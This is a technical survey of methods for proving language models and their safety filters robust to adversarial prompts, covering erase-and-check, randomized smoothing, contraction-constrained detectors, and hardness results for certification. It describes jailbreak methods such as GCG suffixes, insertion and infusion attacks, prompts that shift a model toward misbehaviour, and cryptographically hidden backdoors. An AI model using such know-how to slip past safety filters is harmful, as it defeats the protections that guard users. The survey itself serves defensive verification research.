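People wrote the early compact proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could construct such a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal values at many layers from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories.

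The proof bounds how far the model's real values can be from the crosscoder's reconstruction. If the error after layer $l-1$ is at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference (its Lipschitz constant) and $\tau_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. Suppose each layer can double a difference and adds 0.01. After four layers the bound is 0.15, but after twelve it is about 41. This is the same compounding as in the product of four matrices, now from layer to layer.

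The resulting bound is vacuous for the whole model, meaning that it excludes nothing, but it is not vacuous within a single feed-forward layer. Much of the new error in that layer arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the simplified calculation keeps only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total input that features give a neuron. A penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a reconstruction error about 20% higher. The paper has no comparable formula yet for attention or layer normalisation. Its target is also narrower than the claim about prefixes, since it aims to prove a low average loss on a given dataset, which doesn't contain every possible prompt.

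Other follow-up work supports the basic idea on small problems. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites a 2025 result on networks trained to carry out group operations (algebraic rules such as addition on a clock face), in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a way to stop errors from growing from layer to layer. Each block of the model gets a box of allowed input values and a proof that, for any input in that box, its output stays inside the next block's box. If every block has such a proof, the proofs combine into one for the whole model, and no verifier has to handle all the layers at once. The same proofs would show that a readable stand-in for part of each block, such as a sparse autoencoder, stays close to the original.

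So far, the steps in such a proof don't hold. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the box the verifier can handle is about five times too small. The stand-ins also become less accurate in later layers. A better verifier alone wouldn't fix this, because attacks find larger real errors there too. Training one stand-in with verification in mind cut its certified error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when words were replaced with synonyms.

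GPT-2 itself is part of the problem, because it changed its predicted next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. Among other remedies, the paper proposes retraining the blocks whose outputs fall outside the next box.

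## The case for certifying a modified system instead

If GPT-2 needs retraining before anyone can prove much about it, a developer might as well start with a system that is easy to prove things about. Most people use language models through a service that puts filters and instructions around the network. The developer can change that service until it has a provable property, even if the network inside it still has adversarial strings. The proof only helps while the developer controls access, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters.

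### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start from a safety filter, a program that labels a text as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to $d$ tokens, their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder, then delete the last two, and so on up to the last $d$.
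3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flags any of these texts.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$, and an attacker submits $P + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ has at most $d$ tokens. One of the texts the procedure checks is the submitted prompt without its last $|\alpha|$ tokens, which is $P$, so the procedure refuses.

The proof doesn't depend on how the filter responds to $P + \alpha$. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 21 filter runs cover all 10¹⁰² suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Deleting tokens from the front instead gives the same guarantee for prefixes.

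The filter can be fragile on its own. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small text classifier, to recognise harmful requests. A GCG attack with 12 added tokens made it miss every harmful prompt, but inside erase-and-check the same filter has a certified detection rate of 100%.

Other kinds of attack require more checks. In an insertion attack, the added tokens form one block anywhere in the prompt, while in what Kumar and colleagues call an infusion attack, they can be scattered. The last column gives the number of checks for a submitted prompt of $n = 40$ tokens and $d = 20$.

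| Attack | What the program deletes | Growth | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | the last 1 to $d$ tokens | $d$ | 21 |
| Insertion | every block of up to $d$ tokens | $nd$ | 611 |
| Infusion | every set of up to $d$ tokens | $n^d$ | about 6 × 10¹¹ |

If the attacker can insert $k$ separate blocks, the number of checks grows as $(nd)^k$.

Kumar and colleagues tested their filters on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520. A filter made by prompting Llama 2 flagged 92% of them, and one based on DistilBERT flagged all 120 requests held out of its training data. These are also the certified rates for all three kinds of attack and every $d$, because the guarantee covers exactly the requests that the filter flags in their plain form. It doesn't cover a request that the attacker has reworded.

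A certified rate therefore means little without the rate of false refusals. Chen and colleagues point out that it is very easy to build a detector that catches every plain harmful request. A filter that flags everything would catch them all, and its certificate would have no length limit. Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless text. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a text, 21 checks would refuse 2% of safe prompts and 611 would refuse 46%.

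Real errors are less independent than that. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and real users may write harder ones. For infusions, running time was the main limit. With up to six tokens deleted, DistilBERT labelled 99.2% of safe prompts correctly but took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.01 seconds for the filter alone.

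A faster version checks only a random 30% of the shortened texts. It caught over 90% of GCG's suffix attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. It has no guarantee, because it may skip the one text that equals $P$.

### Randomized smoothing for prompts

Erase-and-check refuses if a single altered copy of the prompt looks harmful. Randomized smoothing instead averages the detector's output over many randomly altered copies. Let $f(z)$ be the output on text $z$, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the random alteration turns prompt $x$ into $z$. The smoothed detector is

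$$g(x) = \sum_z f(z)\,p(z \mid x),$$

and the system refuses when $g(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. A harmful prompt $x$ has a certificate for $d$ tokens if $g(x_{\text{adv}}) \ge \tau$ for every $x_{\text{adv}}$ that differs from $x$ in at most $d$ positions.

The modification can be as simple as masking words. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) defines a smoothed language model that repeatedly masks randomly chosen words and returns the most common answer across these maskings. The attacker may replace a limited share of the words with any others, not only synonyms.

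Masking works because the attacker can't choose which tokens the program masks. Suppose it masks each token independently with probability $\beta$. If two prompts differ in $d$ tokens, then with probability $\beta^d$ the program masks all of them and the two altered copies are identical. The detector's averages for the two prompts can therefore differ by at most $1 - \beta^d$, whatever the detector does with the other copies.

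### The knapsack bound

Chen and colleagues derive a bound for any kind of random alteration. Assume that we know the average on the original prompt, $g(x) = p_A$, and nothing else about the detector. They replace the real $f$ with the worst function $f'$ that has values between 0 and 1 and the same average:

$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}} g(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\ge\; \min_{x_{\text{adv}}}\, \min_{f'} \sum_z f'(z)\,p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z f'(z)\,p(z \mid x) = p_A .$$

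This is a relaxation over detectors, because the real detector is one of the permitted functions. The attacker wants $g$ to be low, so a lower bound on $g$ gives a dual bound on the attack score $1 - g$.

For a fixed $x_{\text{adv}}$, the inner problem is a fractional knapsack. Each altered copy $z$ is an item with weight $p(z \mid x)$ and value $p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}})$. The task is to fill the knapsack to a weight of exactly $p_A$ with the least total value, and $f'(z)$ is the fraction of item $z$ that goes in. The greedy solution is to take items in ascending order of value divided by weight until the knapsack is full.

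A Lagrange multiplier shows why this is optimal. For any $\lambda \ge 0$ and any $f'$ with average $p_A$,

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_z f'(z)\,p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}}) &= \lambda p_A + \sum_z f'(z)\big[p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}}) - \lambda\,p(z \mid x)\big] \\ &\ge \lambda p_A + \sum_z \min\big(0,\; p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}}) - \lambda\,p(z \mid x)\big).\end{aligned}$$

The two sides are equal if $f'$ is 1 for every item with a ratio below $\lambda$ and 0 for every item with a ratio above it. The greedy solution has this form, with $\lambda$ equal to the ratio of the last item it takes. This problem allows fractions, unlike the two-position example with a cost budget, so the best multiplier gives the exact optimum.

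For example, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, and a harmful prompt consists only of A. The program keeps the token with probability 0.7 and replaces it with each of the other three with probability 0.1. Sampling has shown that $g(\text{A})$ is at least 0.85. The attacker submits B instead.

| Altered copy | Weight (from A) | Value (from B) | Ratio | Fraction taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
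| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 | all |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | all |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | half |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 | none |

The total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. The multiplier formula with $\lambda = 1$ gives the same result, 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25. If the threshold is 0.2, the system provably refuses B and, by symmetry, C and D.

If the detector only answers yes or no, $f'$ has to take whole items, which makes this a 0-1 knapsack. The lowest-value set with a weight of at least 0.85 is A, C and D, with a value of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.28, this version certifies the prompt but the fractional one doesn't. However, 0-1 knapsacks can take exponential time to solve, and Chen and colleagues used the fractional version in all their reported experiments.

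The fractional bound is the best possible when only $p_A$ is known. The worst function $f'$ is itself a possible detector. It has the observed average on the original prompt, and its average on the altered prompt equals the bound. Because $p_A$ is the same for this detector and the real one, no method that uses only $p_A$ can prove a better bound. That would require more information, such as a limit on how quickly the real detector's output can change.

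The underlying result is older than its description as a knapsack problem. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits the discrete problem to Guang-He Lee and colleagues in 2019. The rule of sorting by ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about statistical tests.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a long prompt, because there are too many altered copies. The program samples some of them and calculates a number that $p_A$ exceeds with, say, 99.9% confidence. Chen and colleagues prove that a lower $p_A$ never raises the bound, so the program can safely use this number in place of $p_A$. But the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, unlike one from α,β-CROWN or erase-and-check with a deterministic filter.

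### Certified lengths

For masking, the knapsack has only two kinds of items. Copies that show at least one token the attacker would change have a total weight of $1 - \beta^d$ and no value, since the attacked prompt can't produce them. The remaining copies have a ratio of 1. Filling the knapsack gives

$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

The table shows the largest number of changed tokens this formula can certify if $p_A = 0.99$.

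| Share of tokens masked | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 75% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 6 | 37 |

Long certificates need either a detector that recognises a harmful request from a small part of it, or a threshold so low that the system refuses when 1% of the copies look harmful. Chen and colleagues note that, for suffixes, smoothing becomes erase-and-check as the masked share approaches 100%.

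Replacing tokens with random ones never gives a worse bound than masking them if $p_A$ is the same. In the four-token example, masking with the same probability would give a bound of 0.15 instead of 0.25. But the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and with 128,256 tokens both bounds are 0.15 to five decimal places.

With random replacement, Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o safety detector on AdvBench against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. They also tested suffix attacks, in which the attacker replaces tokens inside a padded region of fixed size. For these, they certified a Llama-3-8B detector against an average of 6.41 changed tokens, about a third of the length of a typical GCG suffix.

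### Why the model's own answers are harder

These certificates are for detectors. The same bound applies to the language model's answers if $g$ is the probability of a safe answer, but the result is much weaker.

One option is to certify that the answer doesn't begin with "Sure". A token can't be the most likely one if its probability is below $1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, so Chen and colleagues set the threshold at $1 - 1/|V|$. For 128,256 tokens, that is about 0.999992. Even with $p_A = 1$ and one changed token, the masking formula reaches this threshold only if the program masks each token with probability at least 99.9992%, which would leave almost none of the prompt for the model to answer.

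The other option is to have a judge program check the whole answer. Suppose 99% of answers are safe on the original prompt, the system masks 90% of the tokens, and the attacker changes five. The guaranteed share of safe answers is then 0.58. That is enough for a detector with a threshold of 0.5, because the system still always refuses. But if a model writes its answer from one randomly masked copy of the prompt, up to 42% of answers could be harmful, and an attacker can ask again. To keep that share to 2%, the system would have to mask about 99.8% of the tokens.

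A detector only has to recognise what a prompt is about, but a useful answer depends on the details. Chen and colleagues expect that certifying full answers will need constraints drawn from the network. Computing those constraints would require the bounds that smoothing was meant to avoid.

### Smoothing methods from 2026

Counting changed tokens gives every substitution the same weight. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, a 2026 paper, combines random selection of tokens with Gaussian noise on their vectors. Its certificate depends on how many tokens change and how far their vectors move. The method handles suffixes by first padding the prompt with dummy tokens, so that adding a suffix of a fixed length means replacing those tokens.

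For Gaussian noise alone, the knapsack argument gives a closed formula. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker moves the input by a distance $\delta$,

$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p_A = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0.5, this covers moves of up to 2.3 standard deviations. The finer measure should therefore help most when the new token's vector is close to the old one. An attacker who can choose any token doesn't have to stay close.

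Delattre and colleagues combine the same two kinds of noise for prompts that contain both text and an image. For each number of changed tokens, their certificate specifies how far the image may also change. They prove that separate certificates for text and image can't simply be added together. Suppose the average is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. If a text attack and an image attack can each lower the average by 0.25, neither succeeds alone, but together they might lower it to 0.3.

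Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to make the model itself work with masked prompts. Their system hides a random subset of the user's tokens from attention, but never the developer's instructions. They fine-tune Llama-3-8B on such prompts, then take a majority vote between refusing and complying. With 70% of the tokens kept, the system reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%.

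They also report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for this setting, but their proof doesn't support it. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. In the proof, the winning answer's lead in the vote must exceed $2(1-\rho)$, but the theorem only requires it to exceed $1 - 2\rho$. If 70% of the tokens stay visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, so $\rho = 0.3$ and the lead must exceed 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't be greater than 1. Even under the theorem's condition, their 100,000 samples could certify at most seven changes.

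The table compares the reported median radius with the largest radius the derived condition allows if every sampled copy gives the same answer. The last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Most the proof allows | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
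| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The measured drop in GCG's success still counts as evidence that the defence works against that attack. It just isn't a certificate.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace randomly chosen words with synonyms instead of masking them, then group the altered copies by meaning and let only the largest group vote. With GPT-3.5, they report average certified radii of 1.58 words on film reviews, 3.51 on news topics and 1.16 on school mathematics problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for plain masking. In separate tests with the open model Vicuna, accuracy on unaltered text was 91.0% for reviews and 84.3% for news.

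These gains depend on assumptions that the masking proof doesn't need. That proof limits how far the average can move. Wang and colleagues multiply the limit by a stability factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, but they don't derive its value in their main argument. Synonyms also reveal something about the attacker's words, whereas masking the words in which two prompts differ makes the prompts identical. Changing a word can also change which group is the largest. The certified results are for classification and mathematics, not for harmful requests.

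### Architectures built to be certifiable

Instead of adding noise to a detector, a developer can choose one whose equations are easy to bound. Feng and Stiller's models with short local windows and one global attention head are one such design. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses a state-space model, which reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers called the state. In the linear version,

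$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the vector of the current token, $h_t$ is the state, and the classifier's score is a linear function of $h_t$ and $u_t$.

Suppose an attacker can change every entry of every token vector by up to $\delta$. Let $r_t$ be the largest resulting uncertainty in any entry of the state, and let $\|A\|$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. Interval arithmetic gives

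$$r_t \le \|A\|\,r_{t-1} + \delta\,\|B\| .$$

If $\|A\|$ is below 1, each step shrinks the old uncertainty before adding more, and the total never exceeds $\delta\|B\|/(1-\|A\|)$. Thapliyal calls $\|A\| < 1$ the contraction condition and enforces it with a penalty during training.

The paper compares a contracting classifier with $\|A\| = 0.999$ to an unconstrained one with $\|A\| = 1.091$. After 64 tokens, the uncertainty is bounded by 62 times $\delta\|B\|$ for the first and about 2,900 times for the second. Thapliyal describes the intervals as exact, but carrying them from step to step loses cancellations, as it does in a transformer's forward pass. Since the classifier is linear, multiplying out the matrices first would give the true range of the score. This range can stay bounded even when $\|A\|$ is above 1.

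On online comments, the contracting classifier certified 59% of the correctly classified examples for $\delta = 0.0001$, compared with 41% for the unconstrained one. For $\delta = 0.002$, the contracting classifier certified 13% and the unconstrained one certified none. But a change of 0.0001 is far smaller than the usual distance between a word's vector and the vector of a misspelling, so the certificate doesn't cover even a typical typo.

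Thapliyal's jailbreak detector is a separate, nonlinear model, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. An attack that swapped real tokens evaded it on all 30 plain harmful requests tested. At the default threshold, the detector also flagged 55.7% of difficult but harmless prompts, such as questions about security or medicine. Raising the threshold reduced that to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99% of harmful prompts.

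A simpler detector did at least as well on the paper's main detection measure. This linear probe averages the token vectors of a prompt and applies one linear function to the result. Thapliyal writes that a probe can't provide a certificate, but its simplicity makes one easy to compute, even for real tokens. The probe's score is the average of the scores that the tokens would get one by one. Suppose a harmful request of $n$ tokens scores $a > 0$, and the lowest-scoring token in the vocabulary scores $-c < 0$. The worst suffix of $k$ tokens is that token repeated $k$ times, which gives a score of

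$$\frac{na - kc}{n + k}.$$

This stays positive exactly when $k < na/c$. If a 20-token request scores 3 and the lowest token score is −6, the probe flags the request with any suffix of up to nine tokens. One pass over the vocabulary is enough to prove this, and the certification gap is zero. Ten copies of the worst token bring the score to zero, and more make it negative.

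## The case that the universal claim is out of reach

A linear probe is easy to certify because each token contributes separately to the score, but sceptics doubt that anyone will certify an unmodified language model. They make three claims that are often confused: every language model has an adversarial prompt, no efficient method can prove in general that a model has none, and nobody can prove this from the model's answers alone. These claims rest on different assumptions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

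### Whether every model has an adversarial prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved source of text:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ .$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the model writes the text $s$ when it has no prompt, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved source. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small, but a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved source after the text $s$ are

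$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

An attacker can write sentences typical of $P_-$. If each raises the log-odds by at least $\beta$ on average, enough of them will make up for any positive $\alpha$, however small.

The theorem gives the length. Score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and suppose that the ill-behaved source averages $\gamma$ or lower after any prompt. Then some prompt of

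$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha + \log\frac1\varepsilon + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. For Llama models and behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives between 1.1 and 6.7 sentences. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, they used a copy fine-tuned to misbehave as a stand-in for $P_-$, and about three of its sentences were enough to change the original model's behaviour.

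Common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer samples 1,000 answers and returns the best-behaved one, the length given by the formula grows by $\log(1000)/\beta$, which is about a third of a sentence for $\beta = 20$. Protective instructions from the developer increase the required length in proportion to their own length.

The theorem assumes much of what it concludes. The ill-behaved source has to misbehave after every possible prompt, and it has to remain distinguishable from the other source however long the text gets. A trained model need not contain such a source. A non-zero probability of harm is not enough. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes something harmful 1% of the time, no prompt can raise that probability.

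The theorem also doesn't cover prompts shorter than the length its formula gives. A 20-token prefix, about one sentence, is just below the estimated range. Wolf and colleagues note that a model with a smaller $\alpha$ needs a longer prompt, "so limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory".

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* presents the result as a proof that any finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it, but the theorem is about something else.

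Let $\Gamma$ be the infinite set of prompts that a policy blocks. Only finitely many programs are at most $n$ bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for some prompt $x$ in $\Gamma$, every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of such a statement. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and print the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts. This program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed number for everything else, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. But it outputs a prompt that no program this short can output, so the proof cannot exist.

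The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not how the model responds to it, and the policy blocks that prompt. A guardrail that refuses everything meets the theorem's assumptions, yet no prompt gets past it.

Vassilev also states a version for finite context windows. Its proof needs an $n$ that is larger than the search program but small enough that some prompt still requires a program longer than $n$. A 20-token prompt is about 339 bits, or 42 bytes, which is too small for a search program that contains a realistic safety policy and proof checker. In any case, incompleteness does not rule out proving the bounded claim, because checking every prompt would settle it.

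Some systems have no adversarial prompts, at least by the standard of a fixed judge. Feng and Stiller describe a filter that runs the judge on every finished answer and replaces any it marks as harmful with a fixed safe answer. No prompt can then produce an answer that the judge marks as harmful. The attacker has to find harmful content that the judge doesn't recognise, such as text in an unfamiliar code.

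Whether a particular model has an adversarial string of a particular length is therefore an empirical question. For many models, attacks have already found such strings.

### How hard it is to prove that none exists

Feng and Stiller study how much computation a proof requires. In the basic version of their leakage problem, decoding is deterministic, and the question is whether a given model leaks a secret on any permitted prompt.

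A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Finding a leak is in NP, because anyone can check a leaking prompt by running it and looking at the output.

To show that it is also NP-complete, Feng and Stiller translate a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a model. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$z_1$ or $z_2$ or not $z_3$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The model reads a prompt of ones and zeros as such a choice. It has one unit for each clause. For the clause above, the unit checks whether

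$$z_1 + z_2 - z_3 \ge 0,$$

which fails only when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 0 and $z_3$ is 1, the one case that violates the clause. A final unit checks whether all the clause units are on. If they are, the model prints the secret, and otherwise it prints a harmless text. A leaking prompt is then the same thing as a solution to the puzzle.

Certifying this model means proving that the puzzle has no solution. That makes certification co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The result limits the length of certificates as well as the time needed to find them. Unless NP equals co-NP, which few researchers believe, no sound proof format gives every safe model a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. This applies to branch and bound, cutting planes and any future method.

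The problem is harder when the model samples its answers at random. If the claim is that the probability of a leak stays below a fixed cutoff, such as one half, checking even a single prompt requires counting the random choices that lead to a leak. The problem is back in co-NP if the only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities that the model computes.

### One global head is easy and two layers are hard

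Feng and Stiller also show which models escape this hardness. Take one attention layer with one head and a fixed last token, which supplies the query. Suppose the model leaks exactly when the head's output, a single number, exceeds a limit $c$. Let $b_i(t)$ be the exponential of the attention score when token $t$ is at position $i$, and let $v_i(t)$ be its value. For a prompt with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the condition for a leak is

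$$\frac{\sum_i b_i(t_i)\,v_i(t_i)}{\sum_i b_i(t_i)} > c .$$

The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it gives the equivalent condition

$$\sum_i b_i(t_i)\,\big(v_i(t_i) - c\big) > 0 .$$

Each term now depends on only one position, so the program can choose the best token for each position separately. Vertex-Softmax applies the same step to intervals of scores, but here the program chooses among real tokens, so nothing is relaxed and the answer is exact.

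For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and a fixed request has weight 3 and value 0, so it contributes 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5. The attacker controls two positions, with two possible tokens at each.

| Position and token | Weight | Value | Weight × (value − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, token A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Position 1, token B | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Position 2, token A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Position 2, token B | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

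The largest possible sum is −1.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = −0.4, which is negative, so no prompt leaks. Running all four prompts confirms this, with outputs of 0.38 for AA, 0.44 for AB, 0.41 for BA and 0.45 for BB. The prompt with the highest output (BB) is not the one with the largest sum (AB), but the certificate depends only on the sign of the sum, which is positive exactly when the output exceeds the limit.

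The method extends to deeper models if every layer before the last looks only at a short window of text. With $D - 1$ such layers and windows of $w$ tokens, each key and value in the final head depends on

$$R = 1 + (D-1)(w-1)$$

neighbouring tokens. The program moves through the prompt from left to right. For every possible combination of the last $R - 1$ tokens, it stores the largest sum that any prompt with this ending can reach, and it discards all other prompts with the same ending. This is dynamic programming, and it is still exact. (If a request of at least $R$ tokens follows the prefix, the final query is fixed, because the prefix lies outside its window.)

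Feng and Stiller prove that the running time is polynomial if the vocabulary is fixed and $R$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt length. The size of a real vocabulary makes this much less practical. Two local layers with windows of three tokens give $R = 5$, so the program has to store a sum for every combination of four tokens. There are 2.7 × 10²⁰ combinations with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, compared with 4.3 billion for a model that reads single bytes. The theorem also requires the final head to feed directly into a linear yes-or-no decision, without the feed-forward network and normalisation that follow attention in an ordinary transformer.

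A second head in the final layer adds a second denominator. Clearing both denominators multiplies sums over different positions together, so the problem no longer separates by position. Exact certification becomes co-NP-complete, but in the hard cases the output may differ from the limit by an exponentially small amount. If the output always stays a reasonable distance from the limit, certification is tractable again for any fixed number of heads.

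A second global layer makes the problem hard again, even with only one head in each layer and an output that keeps a reasonable distance from the limit. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each token of the prompt assigns one point to a group. The first layer computes a quantity for each link that depends on the tokens at both of its ends, and the second layer adds these quantities up. This sum over pairs of tokens doesn't split into one term per token. Even GPT-2 small, with its 144 global heads, is far outside the tractable class.

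### What running the model can prove

These hardness results assume that the verifier has the model's weights. An outside auditor often has only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read answers.

Exhaustive checking is unavoidable in that setting. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that the number of queries a sound black-box verifier needs in the worst case grows in proportion to the size of the domain. Feng and Stiller prove an exact version for deterministic methods. Suppose an auditor has tried every prompt except one and seen no leak. A model that leaks only on the remaining prompt would have given the same answers, so the auditor can't yet call the model safe. For 20-token prefixes, this means 10¹⁰² queries. Unlike the hardness results, this argument doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as NP ≠ co-NP.

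Erase-and-check also treats its filter as a black box, yet it needs only 21 filter runs. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies when the auditor knows nothing about how answers to different prompts are related. With erase-and-check, the auditor knows how the surrounding procedure uses the filter's answers.

Agarwal and colleagues propose supplying the missing structure by replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simple machine whose state is a list of numbers. It multiplies the list by a fixed matrix for each token it reads, then turns the final list into one output. Researchers already have tools for comparing and checking such automata.

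The construction starts from the fact that an attention head with a known query can process tokens one at a time if it keeps a running record of the weighted average and its denominator. It then uses a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending, where each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has rank $r$, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of $r$ of them, an automaton with $r$ numbers in its state reproduces the model exactly on all strings up to the chosen length. If the table is only close to rank $r$, the paper bounds the automaton's error.

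The main obstacle is the size of the table, which has about $V^{2\theta}$ entries for beginnings and endings of up to $\theta$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Each entry requires a model output. Trying every string of up to $\theta$ tokens takes only about $V^\theta$ runs. For two tokens, that is 2.7 × 10²⁰ entries against 1.6 × 10¹⁰ runs, so for the bounded claim the full abstraction requires more work than brute force. The abstraction could save work only if a small part of the table determined the rest and someone could prove it. Agarwal and colleagues list such shortcuts as future work and acknowledge that the computation has kept them from trying the method on real transformers. Their construction also covers only one layer.

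### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Defenders of certification reply that NP-hardness describes the worst case in an infinite family of problems. One trained model with one request and one prompt length is a single problem, and its difficulty doesn't follow from the theorems. The travelling salesman problem is also NP-hard, yet researchers have used linear relaxations and branch and bound to prove that a tour of 85,900 cities is the shortest possible. Likewise, α,β-CROWN has settled every ACAS Xu property even though ReLU verification is NP-complete.

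Feng and Stiller weaken this reply in one respect. Their basic proof builds a new model for every logic puzzle, so the hardness may come from the unusual models. To address this, they construct a single transformer with fixed weights. The puzzle is part of the fixed text in the prompt, the attacker chooses the ones and zeros that follow it, and the model checks step by step, in the text it generates, whether they solve the puzzle. Certification is still co-NP-complete as the texts get longer. But this transformer is designed to simulate a general-purpose computer, and Feng and Stiller state that their constructions are idealised and differ from the pretrained models in their experiments.

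A malicious developer could also deliberately make a model hard to check. Feng and Stiller cite work that uses cryptography to hide backdoors in transformers, so that nobody without the key can feasibly find the trigger. There is no obvious reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a backdoor, but a certifier who doesn't trust the developer can't rule one out in advance.

The success of other solvers shows that certification may be possible, but not that it is likely. The linear relaxation in travelling salesman solvers typically comes within about 1% of the length of the shortest tour before any branching. Nobody has a comparable first bound for a deep transformer. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on Yelp reviews, the certified radius fell to about a third of its previous value with each added layer. The case against certifying today's models therefore rests more on these loose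 bounds than on the complexity theorems.

### Bounding the probability of harm instead

Some researchers give up the claim about every prompt and bound an average. Let $\pi(p)$ be the probability of prompt $p$ under a stated distribution, and $q(p)$ the probability that the model's answer to it is harmful. The average risk is

$$\mu = \sum_p \pi(p)\,q(p) .$$

The auditor bounds $\mu$ by drawing prompts from the distribution, running the model and counting the harmful answers. The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) turns the count into an interval that contains $\mu$ at a chosen confidence level. If none of $n$ answers is harmful, the upper end of the 95% interval is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, which is 7.1% for 50 answers. The method needs no access to the weights and works for models of any size.

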